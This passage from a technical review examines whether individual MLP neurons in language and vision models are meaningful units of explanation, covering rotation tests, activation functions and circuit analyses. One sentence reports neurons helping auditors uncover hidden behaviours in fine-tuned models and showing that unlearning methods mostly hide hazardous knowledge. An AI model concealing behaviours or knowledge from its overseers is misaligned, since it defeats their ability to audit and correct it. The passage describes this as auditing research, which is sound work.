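Vision models provide evidence that weak activations can't be ignored. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) set the neurons of ResNet-50, an image classifier, to zero one at a time. For each image, they combined the changes in accuracy and loss into one measure of the neuron's impact. They then added up the absolute values of these impacts and calculated what share came from the images that activated the neuron most.

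The 0.2% of images that activated a neuron most strongly accounted for only 1.5% of the average neuron's impact, and the top 10% accounted for 31%. The strongest activations mattered more than others, especially in the last group of layers, where the top 10% accounted for 39%. But the 15 strongest images, which one popular method uses to explain neurons, accounted for only about 0.26% of the impact.

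These figures can be consistent with the result for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B because the two tests measure different things. Suppose that removing a neuron's weak activations slightly improves 500 predictions and worsens 500 others by the same amount. A test of average loss would find no effect, but Oikarinen and Weng would count all 1,000 changes. Weak activations may therefore be unimportant for a model's average performance but still necessary to explain particular predictions. The models are also very different, so there is no reason to expect an image classifier's percentages to carry over to a language model.

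A neuron can also respond weakly to something quite different from what activates it strongly. One ResNet-50 neuron responds strongly to snow and skiing and less strongly to dog-like animals. Sled dogs might connect the two. Recursive generalization allows this kind of link, which is easy to think of afterwards. Oikarinen and Weng prefer to describe a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts. The terms for this one include 2.78 × snowmobile, 2.60 × ski and 1.97 × sled. Anyone can test such a formula by using it to predict the neuron's activation on new images.

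Tigges and colleagues limit their claims accordingly. They find that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. Within those ranges, stronger activations affect the model more and are easier to describe precisely.

### Roles and descriptions

Tigges and colleagues determine how many functions a neuron has by examining its circuits as well as the text that activates it. They trace which earlier neurons drive a particular activation and which later neurons use the result, then group activations with similar connections into modes. Most neurons have only one mode, or one that accounts for nearly all of their effect. For example, one neuron has a main mode for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

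This method is useful because circuits can reveal that the network processes two texts in the same way even when they look unrelated to us. But researchers must choose how similar two sets of connections have to be to count as one mode, and the number of modes depends on that choice. The method also doesn't require a privileged basis, since one can trace the causes and effects of activity along any direction. To show that neurons are special, one has to compare them with random directions, as Tigges and colleagues also did.

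The researchers then used AI agents to write a description of each neuron and tested the descriptions in several ways. Using only the description, a judge model could tell text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, though. If a neuron responds only to news about Denver's sports teams, the description "text about Colorado" would still separate its examples from almost any random passage.

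High accuracy is also less informative for neurons that rarely activate. Suppose a neuron activates on 1% of passages, and the judge is right about 95% of the passages that activate it and 95% of those that don't. Out of 10,000 passages, the judge would pick out 95 of the 100 that activate the neuron, but also 495 of the 9,900 that don't. Only about 16% of the passages it picked would activate the neuron.

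DeepTech深科技 describes a harder test from Cammarata's essay. Agents used the descriptions of 200 randomly chosen neurons to write new texts that should activate each neuron and similar texts that should not. Among the descriptions that the team could evaluate, 76% of the positive examples produced strong activations, compared with 11% of the near misses. The descriptions therefore capture much more than a general topic, though about a quarter of the positive examples did not produce the predicted strong activation. Agents also wrote texts that activated some neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

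In another test, Tigges and colleagues removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values that a model had predicted from the description. This undid 73% of the damage that the best possible replacement would have undone. For example, if removing the neuron raised the loss by 0.010 and the best possible replacement lowered it by 0.008, the predicted values would lower it by about 0.006. This is better evidence of understanding than detection alone, because the description has to be accurate enough for the predicted values to partly substitute for the real ones. The result applies only to strong activations.

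All of these results depend on the text the researchers used. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that interpretability is most valuable in unfamiliar situations, where a model might behave in ways its developers did not expect. Ordinary text may not reveal what neurons do in those situations. The post suggests trying random words, strings that make models malfunction, jailbreaks, system prompts and patterns the model has to learn from the prompt. It also proposes judging an explanation by whether it predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

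### Judging neurons by what they add

Shone and Dunlap look at how a neuron affects the output rather than at which inputs activate it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct seems polysemantic judged by its inputs, because it activates for both a password cracker and a Gospel author. Its effect on the output is much simpler, since it adds "John" in both cases. An automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention John at all.

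To read an output vector, Shone and Dunlap use the J-lens, a technique from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026). Elie's *J-space, open models* explains the calculation. One makes a small change to the residual stream at layer ℓ and records how the stream changes at the final layer. Averaging over many prompts and positions gives a matrix J_ℓ, which describes that layer's typical influence. If w is a neuron's output vector and U is the matrix that converts the final stream into token scores, then

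U J_ℓ w

gives a score for each token. At the negative pole, the neuron adds a multiple of −w, so all the scores change sign and the lowest token moves to the top. That is where "John" appears for this neuron.

In the cases they sampled, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This is good evidence that output vectors are less mixed than the texts that activate them. But the mix of activating texts is still a problem. "This neuron adds John" explains how the name reached the output. To explain why it did so after a question about password crackers, one still needs to know what opened the neuron's gate.

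Any direction r in the space of neuron activations has a fixed output vector, just as a neuron does, because an amount c along r adds c times W_out r to the residual stream. The same is true of a sparse autoencoder's learned directions. A neuron differs in its coefficient, which the layer computes by passing the neuron's own inputs through the nonlinearity. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) calls a neuron a "context-gated steering vector". The privileged basis explains the gating, but the claim that the vector has one meaning comes from measurement.

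That meaning could also change with the strength of the activation. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a vector that steers a language model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths. Hewitt also found pairs of vectors that each steer towards one task but whose sum steers towards an unrelated task. A neuron's output vector also varies in strength and is always added along with many others. Because Hewitt designed these vectors to behave this way, they show that a direction can have several meanings, but not that neurons' output vectors often do. The J-lens could miss such cases because it averages over contexts.

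Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that they keep roughly the same meaning across most of them. This makes it easier to compare neurons in different layers, and addresses another worry among researchers, that the same direction might mean different things at different depths. Such stability is possible because all layers share the residual stream, but training didn't have to produce it. The result concerns directions in the stream, so it would matter just as much for learned features.

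Their results on facts are more mixed. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, so an explanation of even one fact can be long. But those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. A reader of the explanation would therefore see many relevant neurons, whereas with a strongly superposed code they would see apparently random ones.

Shone and Dunlap also asked whether neurons are useful without further training. Single neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding neurons' output vectors steered models about as well as trained methods did. Neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours hidden in fine-tuned models, and helped show that most of the tested methods for making a model forget hazardous knowledge seem to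 hide it instead. These uses would be surprising if most neurons were arbitrary mixtures, though they don't require neurons to be the best units.

### Connections through the residual stream

Even perfectly understandable neurons could have connections that are hard to interpret. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) made this point in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, two months before Cammarata's essay. They still regard neurons as polysemantic, but their argument would apply to any units that communicate through the residual stream.

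The direct connection from one neuron to a later one is the dot product of the first neuron's output vector and the second neuron's input weights. Because there are far more neurons than stream dimensions, most of these products can't be exactly zero. In a stream with 4,096 dimensions, two random vectors of length 1 have a typical dot product of about 1/64. If 10,000 earlier neurons are active with strength 1 and have random output vectors, their combined effect on a later neuron is typically about √10,000/64, or 1.6, compared with 1 for a single neuron whose output vector matches the later neuron's input weights perfectly.

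Training probably keeps the harmful part of this interference well below the random level. But some connections between neurons may still serve no useful purpose, and a large weight doesn't show that the model uses a connection. Turner and colleagues report that many connections between learned features in Claude 3.5 Haiku went unused over millions of tokens, because the features they linked were never active together. Cammarata's team avoids unused connections by tracing how neurons affect one another on particular inputs. The team has examined up to 100,000 traces, though each describes only the input it came from.

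## Do features line up with neurons because of the nonlinearity?

Defenders and critics of neurons as units of explanation agree that the nonlinearity singles out the neuron axes, but they disagree about whether it also leads training to align features with those axes.

Researchers have tested this in two ways. A rotation test compares the neurons in a trained layer with random directions. If the neurons are no easier to interpret than the random directions, features haven't lined up with them. If they are easier, features have lined up with them, but the nonlinearity may not be the cause, because the Adam optimiser also acts along the neuron axes. Finding the cause requires a second test, in which researchers train networks that differ only in their nonlinearity.

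### Neurons compared with random directions

The dot product v · h of a layer's activations h and a random unit vector v can serve as the activation of an imaginary neuron. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues used this to compare random directions with real neurons in AlexNet and in a network trained on handwritten digits. For each neuron or direction, they looked at what the held-out images with the highest values had in common. In the digit network, one neuron picked out diagonal strokes, but one random direction picked out loops at the lower left just as clearly. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the meaning is in the activation space as a whole and not in individual neurons.

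Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, reached the opposite conclusion. They studied the 256 units in the fifth convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise places. Each unit produces a map of activations across the image. They marked where each unit's top 0.5% of activations occurred and compared these positions with human labels of objects, textures, colours and other concepts. A unit's score for a concept was the area both marked and labelled, divided by the area marked or labelled. A unit counted as a detector if it scored above 0.04 for some concept.

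After a random rotation of the 256 activations, the layer had detectors for 80% fewer distinct concepts. Smaller rotations caused smaller drops. The next layer can undo any such rotation exactly, so the rotated network classifies images just as well. Good performance therefore does not guarantee interpretable units. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) reports a significant drop in the number of concepts detected in two more AlexNets, trained on other sets of images.

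The two methods can disagree even about the same direction. Suppose one neuron responds only to dogs and another only to wheels. Each object fills 0.5% of image positions, the two never overlap, and each neuron's activations on its object are spread evenly between 0 and 10. The direction (0.8, 0.6) gives values of up to 8 for dogs and up to 6 for wheels. Its strongest examples are all dogs, so it looks like a clean dog detector to anyone who checks only those. But the top 0.5% of positions are about 57% dogs and 43% wheels, and the overlap score for dogs is 0.4, compared with 1 for the dog neuron. A random direction in AlexNet's fifth layer mixes 256 units instead of two, so its score would usually be much lower.

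Bau and colleagues have the stronger evidence because they scored every unit against labels, while Szegedy and colleagues judged sets of images by eye and gave no count. However, the method Bau and colleagues used can't match a unit to a concept that is missing from the labels. Neither experiment compared different nonlinearities or optimisers, so even a clear advantage for neurons wouldn't show what caused it.

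The same limit applies to the random-direction baselines that Tigges and colleagues ran on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They studied the right kind of layer, but only in one trained model, with one activation function and one training history.

### Rotation tests with and without a ReLU

Godfrey and colleagues repeated the test of Bau and colleagues on three image classifiers, this time varying the nonlinearity. They measured the output of residual blocks, the groups of layers whose results the network adds to a running sum. ResNet-50 applies a ReLU to that output. The other two models, a ResNet-50 without this ReLU and ConvNeXt, have no activation function there.

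In the ordinary ResNet-50, the share of interpretable units fell as the rotation increased. In the modified version it stayed about the same, and in ConvNeXt it rose. The last two models, which lack the ReLU, also had far fewer units that matched any concept. These results are what one would expect if the ReLU causes the alignment.

The three models may differ in other ways that affect alignment, though. Godfrey and colleagues trained the modified ResNet-50 themselves, using SGD with momentum, but downloaded the other two already trained. When they also rotated a layer inside the residual blocks of both ResNets, the share of interpretable units tended to rise. That doesn't fit the idea that ReLUs make coordinates easier to interpret than random directions throughout a network.

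The ConvNeXt result is a reason for caution about Cammarata's finding that nearly all the neurons in that network's last layer are easy to interpret. The two measurements used different standards and may concern different coordinates, but a high share of easily interpreted neurons shows alignment only if random directions are harder to interpret.

### What a trained layer loses when rotated

A rotation test can measure performance instead of interpretability. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, trained a small image classifier to 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with SGD. They rotated the inputs to the first layer's ReLUs, froze that layer and retrained the rest, then did the same to the second layer, and so on. Even after retraining, the error rose about as much as it did when the frozen layers had random, untrained weights.

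A rotation before a ReLU changes what the layer computes but doesn't necessarily make it worse. If the weights are independent Gaussian numbers, a rotated set is as likely as the original, so rotating an untrained layer doesn't make it worse on average. If a trained layer becomes as bad as an untrained one when rotated, training must have adapted it to its particular axes. Adam can't be the reason here, because it wasn't used to train this network.

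This is good evidence that training with a nonlinearity makes the neuron axes matter, but not that each neuron represents only one feature. In the toy network that computed absolute values, some neurons served two features, and other neurons cancelled the resulting errors. Rotating that layer would also hurt the network's performance.

Brown and colleagues then tested whether separate training runs lead to the same neurons. They paired the neurons of two networks so that the activations matched as closely as possible. The match was almost the same in a standard ResNet20 as in one 32 times as wide, although wide networks would be expected to come close to a single best way of placing features on neurons if one existed. At all but the narrowest widths, two trained networks matched less well than two untrained ones. Giving two networks the same frozen early blocks made their later neurons match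 much better, so the arrangement depends partly on what the early layers happen to learn.

Khosla and Williams had a more positive result in *Soft Matching Distance* (2023). They found that the axes of separately trained image classifiers match better than chance, even when the networks have different architectures or training datasets. They compared the original axes with rotated axes for the same activations, whereas Brown and colleagues compared trained networks with untrained ones. Both results can be right if the neurons of different networks have something in common but are far from identical.

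### Preferred axes in brains

Neuroscientists face a similar choice of units, and many of their methods compare the overall geometry of brain activity while ignoring what single neurons respond to. In *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) ask whether the responses of single neurons are arbitrary. According to a related study, *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* (Srivastava, Williams and colleagues, 2025), high-level perceptual areas favour certain axes consistently across people, even over alternatives with the same information and geometry, so the responses are not arbitrary.

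Artificial networks develop neurons that respond to particular categories even though they have no human needs, so the brain's selective responses to faces or food may not simply reflect how much these things matter to people. Srivastava and colleagues therefore tested whether preferred axes help with the task. They trained 180 small classifiers on CIFAR-10, rewarding half for matching one layer of a reference network and half for differing from it. The networks rewarded for matching were more accurate whichever layer was used, and the gap was larger for deeper layers.

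The result is consistent with an effect of the nonlinearity, but every network had one, so the experiment can't show that it is the cause. The similarity measure also depends on the layer's overall geometry as well as its axes, so a network that has to differ from a good solution in both might do worse even if the axes didn't matter.

There is also evidence of special axes where no nonlinearity acts. Robinson and Bonner (2025), in *What governs the emergence of brain-like specialized neurons in artificial neural networks?*, used the layer outputs of vision models to predict one person's brain activity, recorded with fMRI. They kept only the coordinates that contributed most and measured how well these predicted the activity on their own. In several vision transformers, a small share of the original coordinates predicted it much better than the same share after a random rotation, even though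 those layer outputs don't pass through an elementwise nonlinearity.

The effect also varied between models with the same architecture, and was stronger in those trained without labels or to match images to text than in those trained to classify labelled images. Robinson and Bonner suggest that optimisers like Adam might be responsible, but this is only a hypothesis because they compared training methods, not optimisers. Still, a special axis can evidently arise without a nonlinearity acting along it, so researchers can't assume that the nonlinearity explains every special axis.

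### Softmax linear units

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, changed the nonlinearity in language models with the specific aim of lining features up with neurons. GELU multiplies each neuron's input by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on that input alone. The softmax linear unit, or SoLU, uses a number that also depends on the other neurons. If the inputs are z₁, z₂ and so on, the activation of neuron i is

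zᵢ × e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + …).

With inputs (4, 0, 0, 0), the first neuron's activation is about 3.8. The inputs (2, 2, 2, 2) form a vector of the same length, but each neuron's activation is only 0.5, so the activation vector has length 1. Features spread over many neurons become weak, so training more strongly favors giving an important feature its own neuron. GELU already privileges the neuron axes, so this experiment tests the effect of strengthening that preference rather than introducing it.

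SoLU alone seemed to make neurons much clearer, but the models then performed like ones 30–50% smaller. Adding a LayerNorm after SoLU removed this performance loss. To measure the benefit, the researchers took 60 random neurons from each of five SoLU models and five ordinary ones. Without knowing which type of model each neuron came from, they spent a minute or two on passages that activated it strongly and judged whether a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations.

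In models with 1 to 40 layers, the share of neurons that passed rose from about 35% to about 60%. In the largest model, which had 64 layers and 50 billion parameters, it rose only from 33% to 42%. That is a difference of about five neurons in 60, which could easily be chance.

Both types of model had the same training settings, so a difference in optimiser can't explain the improvement. The extra LayerNorm might explain some of it, because a 16-layer model with the LayerNorm but without SoLU scored about halfway between the other two.

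The LayerNorm also cancels the division in SoLU's softmax. The softmax divides every neuron's value by the same sum, and the LayerNorm's output stays the same when all its inputs are multiplied by the same positive number. The model therefore computes exactly what it would with the simpler elementwise function z × e^z. However, Elhage and colleagues examined activations before the LayerNorm, where the division still has an effect. The sum differs from token to token, so dividing by it can change which passages activate a neuron most strongly. Some of the rise from 35% to 60% may therefore come from where they measured rather than what the models learned.

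Their more serious warning is that SoLU may have made some features clearer while making others harder to find. When a feature is spread over many neurons, SoLU makes it small, but the LayerNorm can make it large again if no stronger feature is present. Later layers can then use a feature that is almost invisible in the SoLU activations. One researcher checked this informally by sorting about a thousand examples for a neuron that responds to "left" and "right", especially in descriptions of the body. Among weak activations, unrelated examples were much more common after the LayerNorm than before it.

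After publication, the researchers became more pessimistic about their measure, because a design that favours clean strong activations may leave the weaker ones mixed. They also scored only neurons, so it is unknown whether random directions in the SoLU models became clearer too. *Softmax Linear Units* shows that changing the architecture can make neurons look much clearer with little loss in performance, but it is weaker evidence that more features lined up with neurons.

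### Activation functions without preferred axes

Bird (2025), in *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions*, removed the preference for the neuron axes altogether. Half of the networks used ordinary tanh on each coordinate. The other half used a radial version,

tanh(‖z‖) × z / ‖z‖,

where ‖z‖ is the length of z. This function shortens a vector but keeps its direction. Along an axis the two functions agree, and both turn (√2, 0) into about (0.89, 0). The vector (1, 1) has the same length but lies between the axes. Ordinary tanh turns it into (0.76, 0.76), which has length 1.08, while the radial version gives (0.63, 0.63), which still has length 0.89.

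The networks were autoencoders that compressed small photographs into a few numbers, 18 in the main experiments, and then reconstructed them. Bird looked at how densely the activations of this compressed layer gathered near planes through pairs of axes. With ordinary tanh, the activations moved into narrow beams during training, mostly along the axes or on diagonals between them. With radial tanh, they usually stayed spread out. Some deeper radial networks formed clusters, but not along the axes. Bird saw a similar contrast with Leaky-ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of setting them to zero.

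Two design details make this strong evidence about the cause. Bird measured the compressed layer before any activation function was applied, so the later nonlinearity must have shaped the beams through training rather than by squashing or clipping the activations directly. Bird also trained the networks by gradient descent with momentum, which rules out Adam as the cause. An earlier paper, *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025), reports that when the activation function privileges a different set of axes, the activations line up with those axes instead.

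Activations can align with the axes without each neuron representing one feature. A beam on a diagonal means two or more coordinates are large together. In one of the networks, all the beams were diagonal, so no single coordinate would have been a good label for any of them, even though the nonlinearity had clearly organised the activations around the axes. Bird's measure also shows only where activations gather, not whether a beam corresponds to anything recognisable.

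The networks are also very different from language models. Bird's compressed layer had at most 32 coordinates, while a language model's MLP hidden layer has thousands of neurons and is wider than the stream that feeds it. The task may matter too. Radial networks usually reconstructed the images more accurately, perhaps because gathering activations into beams discards detail that reconstruction needs. Next-token prediction might benefit more from sharp distinctions.

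### Separating the nonlinearity from the optimiser

Brown and colleagues and Bird both found that axes can matter without Adam, so the nonlinearity can probably produce some alignment by itself. How much of the alignment in a language model's neurons it explains is still unclear. The decisive experiment would vary the nonlinearity and the optimiser independently and measure alignment in the MLP hidden layer. None of the studies above does this. The simplest version would train four kinds of language model:

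| | Adam | Muon, or SGD with momentum |
|---|---|---|
| Elementwise nonlinearity | Both could cause alignment | Only the nonlinearity could |
| Radial nonlinearity | Only Adam could | Neither could |

In each model, researchers would score neurons and random directions without knowing which were which, using examples from the whole range of activations. They could also count how many learned features a single neuron explains, as Nanda did for a one-layer model. The model with a radial nonlinearity and Muon is the control. If its neurons were still easier to interpret than random directions, something else must be singling out the axes, such as a separate learned gain for each neuron.

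Comparing four models would also show whether the effect of one cause depends on the other. Adam might create large activations along the neuron axes whatever the nonlinearity, but those activations might be meaningful only when each neuron has its own nonlinear function. An experiment that changed only the optimiser, or only the nonlinearity, would miss this.

The models would need to predict text about equally well, because a model that has learned less may have fewer features to align. Muon is therefore more practical than SGD, which learns language slowly. The radial nonlinearity could be the harder part. Bird cautions that transformers may have evolved to suit elementwise functions and might need a careful redesign to work well without them.

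## Neurons, groups of neurons and learned features tested by intervention

Even if features line up with neurons, explaining a behaviour in terms of neurons is useful only if a manageable number of them account for it. Researchers can find out how many matter for a particular choice by switching off the others. They can run similar tests on learned features, groups of neurons and parts of a neuron.

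### Measuring how few units are enough

Arora and colleagues used a subject-verb agreement benchmark by Marks and colleagues. Each item pairs a sentence that has a singular subject with one that has a plural subject. After "The secretaries near the cars", the model should prefer "have" to "has", and after "The secretary near the cars", it should prefer "has". The benchmark has four sentence templates, including a very short one ("The parents") and two with relative clauses ("The athlete that the managers like"). For each template, the researchers selected neurons using 300 pairs and tested the selection on 40 others. Most of these experiments used the base version of Llama 3.1 8B.

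The score m for a sentence is the model's score for the correct verb form minus its score for the wrong one. To test a circuit C, they replaced the activation of every unit outside it with that unit's average over the dataset. Let M be the full model, ∅ the model with all units replaced in this way, and C̄ everything except the circuit. With m averaged over the test sentences,

faithfulness = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

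completeness = [m(C̄) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0. Suppose m is 5 for the full model and 1 with everything replaced. If m is 4.6 when only the circuit works normally and 1.4 when everything except the circuit does, faithfulness is 0.9 and completeness is 0.1. Both measures are necessary because a model may have an equivalent backup mechanism. A circuit that left out the backup could have perfect faithfulness, but the rest of the model would still choose the right verb.

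Errors on individual sentences can cancel in these formulas, as they can in average loss. A circuit of MLP neurons leaves attention running normally, so it explains only the MLP layers' part in the choice.

### Choosing which neurons to keep

Nobody can test every possible set of neurons, so Arora and colleagues estimated each neuron's contribution and kept those with the highest estimates. They first used a standard method called integrated gradients. If a neuron's activation is v′ for one sentence of a pair and v for the other, its estimated contribution is

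(v − v′) × (average gradient of m as the activation moves from v′ to v).

The average matters because the gradient at a single point can be misleading. Suppose m depends on the neuron through ReLU(v − 1), and the activation rises from 0 to 2. The true change in m is 1. The gradient at v = 2 is also 1, and multiplying it by the change in activation gives an estimate of 2. The gradient is 0 over the first half of the path and 1 over the second, so its average is ½, which gives the correct estimate of 1. The researchers approximated this average in ten steps, each of which required a backward pass through the model.

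Their second method, RelP, needs only one backward pass. They developed it at the same time as Jafari and colleagues and use that group's name for it. RelP simplifies the model for a particular sentence by treating some quantities as constants, including the attention weights and the number by which RMSNorm divides. It also treats SiLU(z) as z multiplied by a fixed number.

After these changes, a gated neuron still multiplies two values that depend on the input. If its gate contributes 3 and its up value is 2, the product is 6, but multiplying each value by its gradient and adding the results gives 3 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 12. RelP therefore halves these gradients so the contributions add up to 6. The simplified model is only used to select neurons, and the tests of faithfulness and completeness use the original model.

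### Two hundred neurons

With integrated gradients, circuits built from MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than similarly faithful circuits built from the coordinates of the MLP's output, but still somewhat larger than circuits built from sparse autoencoder features. With RelP instead, MLP activations and sparse autoencoder features gave circuits of similar size, and about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness.

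Two hundred neurons are less than 0.01% of the candidates in a six-token sentence. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with 14,336 neurons each, and Arora and colleagues counted each neuron once per token, which gives about 2.75 million candidates.

The main pattern held when neurons were selected without using the paired sentences, and when activations were replaced with zero instead of the average. In Gemma 2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, neurons again gave much smaller circuits than MLP outputs and came close to autoencoder features. Some neurons in the Llama circuits are easy to interpret. For example, one in layer 17 responds to plural nouns in several languages. The neurons selected at the subject were mostly in the middle layers and often tracked whether the noun was plural. Those selected at the last word before the verb were in very late layers and tracked the form of the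 verb.

These results don't establish that neurons are better units than learned features. The autoencoders reconstruct MLP outputs, attention outputs or the residual stream, so the comparison changes the place in the network as well as the type of unit. The measured size of a circuit also depends on the selection method. RelP helped neurons a lot, helped features of MLP outputs slightly and did not help features of the residual stream, so a method better suited to learned features might make their circuits smaller again. But neurons need no extra training and leave no reconstruction error, so even just matching learned features on circuit size removes one of the main reasons for replacing neurons.

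A list of two hundred neurons also doesn't amount to an explanation, because it doesn't show how the neurons affect each other. To study these effects, Arora and colleagues started with the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, which have up to 500,000 possible connections in a sentence. They needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness of over 80%. They acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and suggest grouping neurons and improving their descriptions.

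### Does the privileged basis explain the hundredfold gap?

Arora and colleagues hypothesise that activations give smaller circuits than outputs because the elementwise nonlinearity makes the neuron axes a privileged basis. This explanation is plausible, but activations and outputs also differ in other ways.

Activations and outputs also differ in number, with 14,336 activations but only 4,096 outputs in each layer. Circuits might be smaller when there are fewer units to choose from, and if circuit size is measured as a share of the available units to adjust for this, the gap is closer to 350-fold. But having more units can also make it easier to describe the same computation with only a few of them, which is why sparse autoencoders use large dictionaries. The activations might therefore allow smaller circuits because there are more of them, regardless of which axes are used.

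The MLP outputs ranked highest by contribution were concentrated in the last two layers, while the highest-ranked neurons were spread more evenly through the model. A small circuit made of MLP outputs could therefore leave out the middle layers, where many of the selected neurons track whether the subject is plural.

Part of this difference must come from how each layer's contribution is divided among its units. The layer's output is a matrix times its neurons' activations, so with RelP the neurons' contributions add up to the same total as those of the output coordinates. Suppose a single neuron's activation rises by 2, its output vector is (1, 1, −1), and the gradients of m for the three output coordinates are 1, 2 and 2. The coordinates contribute 2, 4 and −4, and the neuron contributes their sum, 2. Keeping the neuron preserves this effect exactly, but keeping only the coordinate with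 the highest contribution doubles it, because the other two contributions, which sum to −2, are left out.

This example shows why a few neurons can require many output coordinates, but it assumes that the effect comes from a few neurons. To test whether the neuron axes are responsible for that concentration, one could randomly rotate the activations and build circuits from each layer's 14,336 rotated coordinates. Arora and colleagues do not report this test, which would change only the axes and keep the number of coordinates, the layers and each layer's total contribution the same.

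Finding much larger circuits after rotation would support their explanation. This result seems likely, because rotation would spread one neuron's strong activation over many coordinates. But the difference in circuit size could still come from the Adam optimizer rather than the nonlinearity.

### From Dallas to Austin

A model can answer "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" in two steps, by identifying the state as Texas and then its capital as Austin. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced these steps using learned features. Arora and colleagues looked for the same steps in the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They kept neurons that contributed at least 0.5% of the combined score of the model's five most likely next tokens, and removed 12 that were active on every task, which left 257. From these they chose 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them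 into six groups that matched the earlier study.

| Group | Neurons | Examples of what they respond to or promote |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | "Capital" in English or several languages; Washington, D.C. |
| State | 6 | "State" in English or several languages; statehood |
| Dallas | 2 | Mainly Houston; various places in Texas |
| Texas | 2 | Texas |
| Say a capital | 4 | Contexts that call for the name of a capital |
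| Say Austin | 3 | Words ending in "un" |

To test the groups, the researchers multiplied the activations of one group at a time by a number between −4 and 4. Every group except "state" could change the model's top answer, and the changes fitted the groups' supposed roles. For instance, when they suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capital of a different state.

The intermediate step through Texas therefore does affect the answer. The diagram of 23 neurons is less convincing as a complete account, because the researchers chose them by hand for their clear descriptions and left out 234 others. Steering shows that a group can change the answer, but showing that the 23 neurons are enough to produce it would require switching off the rest. The group names also suggest that the neurons are more specific than they are. Neither neuron in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Dallas,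 so identifying the city may take both of them, or other neurons as well.

Arora and colleagues tested a single neuron more broadly, on 50 questions of the same type. They chose neuron 8079 in layer 23, at its negative pole, because it had the largest contribution in the "say a capital" group. Multiplying its activation by values from 0 to 2 could, in most cases, switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas". Some effect was to be expected because they had selected the neuron for its large contribution. The effect's similarity across questions and its match with the neuron's description are more informative.

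Results on other tasks were more mixed. The researchers tested opposites, such as "hot" and "cold", with 54 prompts in nine languages. They found hundreds of neurons that tracked the language and tens that tracked the word or the type of contrast, but none that represented "opposite" in every prompt.

For two-digit addition, each possible last digit had at least one neuron whose contribution separated sums ending in that digit from other sums. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 0 or 1 is perfect separation, the best neuron for each digit scored at least 0.9 or at most 0.1. In a check for neurons that tracked the remainder after division by 3, 7 or 9, which should be useless for decimal addition, scores stayed between about 0.4 and 0.6.

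One of the addition neurons contributes when the sum ends in 7. Its automatically generated description was about years such as 2017 in texts on US presidents. This description gives a hint of the neuron's role in arithmetic, but nobody could have predicted that role from it.

### When changing one neuron isn't enough

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* had reached a much more negative conclusion about single neurons in 2023. It tested GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons, starting with 300 neurons whose explanations had scored at least 0.8. On average, 64% of the test phrases that matched an explanation activated the neuron, and the explanation covered 50% of the phrases that activated it.

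The researchers then tested whether the neurons carried the information that the neurons' explanations described. If a neuron represents years, and the model is run on "The year after 2023 is" with that neuron set to the activation it had for "The year after 2000 is", the model should answer 2001. They ran similar tests on converting units, comparing numbers, choosing verb tenses and naming capitals, and changed between 1% and 100% of the neurons at a time.

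They compared three ways of choosing the neurons. Choosing those with the best GPT-4 explanations worked about as well as choosing at random, except for neurons about numbers. Choosing neurons whose activity best matched the relevant words in the test sentences worked far better. In the first layer of GPT-2 XL, the top 20% of neurons by this measure (1,280 of 6,400) accounted for 80% of the effect. The researchers found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the model's behaviour in the expected way, and concluded that individual neurons are not the best unit for understanding causal effects.

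This doesn't necessarily conflict with the "say a capital" neuron. The models, the ways of choosing neurons and the tests all differ. Arora and colleagues selected their neurons by estimated effect on the answer. A single activation value can easily turn a step such as "name the capital" up or down, but to replace 2023 with 2000, it would have to specify one year out of many. If 200 neurons share that information equally, changing one alters only 0.5% of it, even if each has a clear role.

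The 2023 results are therefore good evidence that some information is spread over many neurons, and that a description based on the text that activates a neuron can be a poor guide to the neuron's causal role. They are weaker evidence against using neurons as parts of a larger circuit. They also don't show that groups of neurons are easier to describe. A classifier trained to predict whether a phrase fitted an explanation had an F1 score (which balances false alarms and misses) of 0.73 using 16 neurons with similar explanations, and 0.69 using 16 random neurons.

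### Groups of neurons that are active together

If information is spread over many neurons, the natural unit might be a group of them. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, find groups by looking for neurons that are active together. Each column of a matrix A holds a layer's activations for one token. They approximate it as

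A ≈ ZY,

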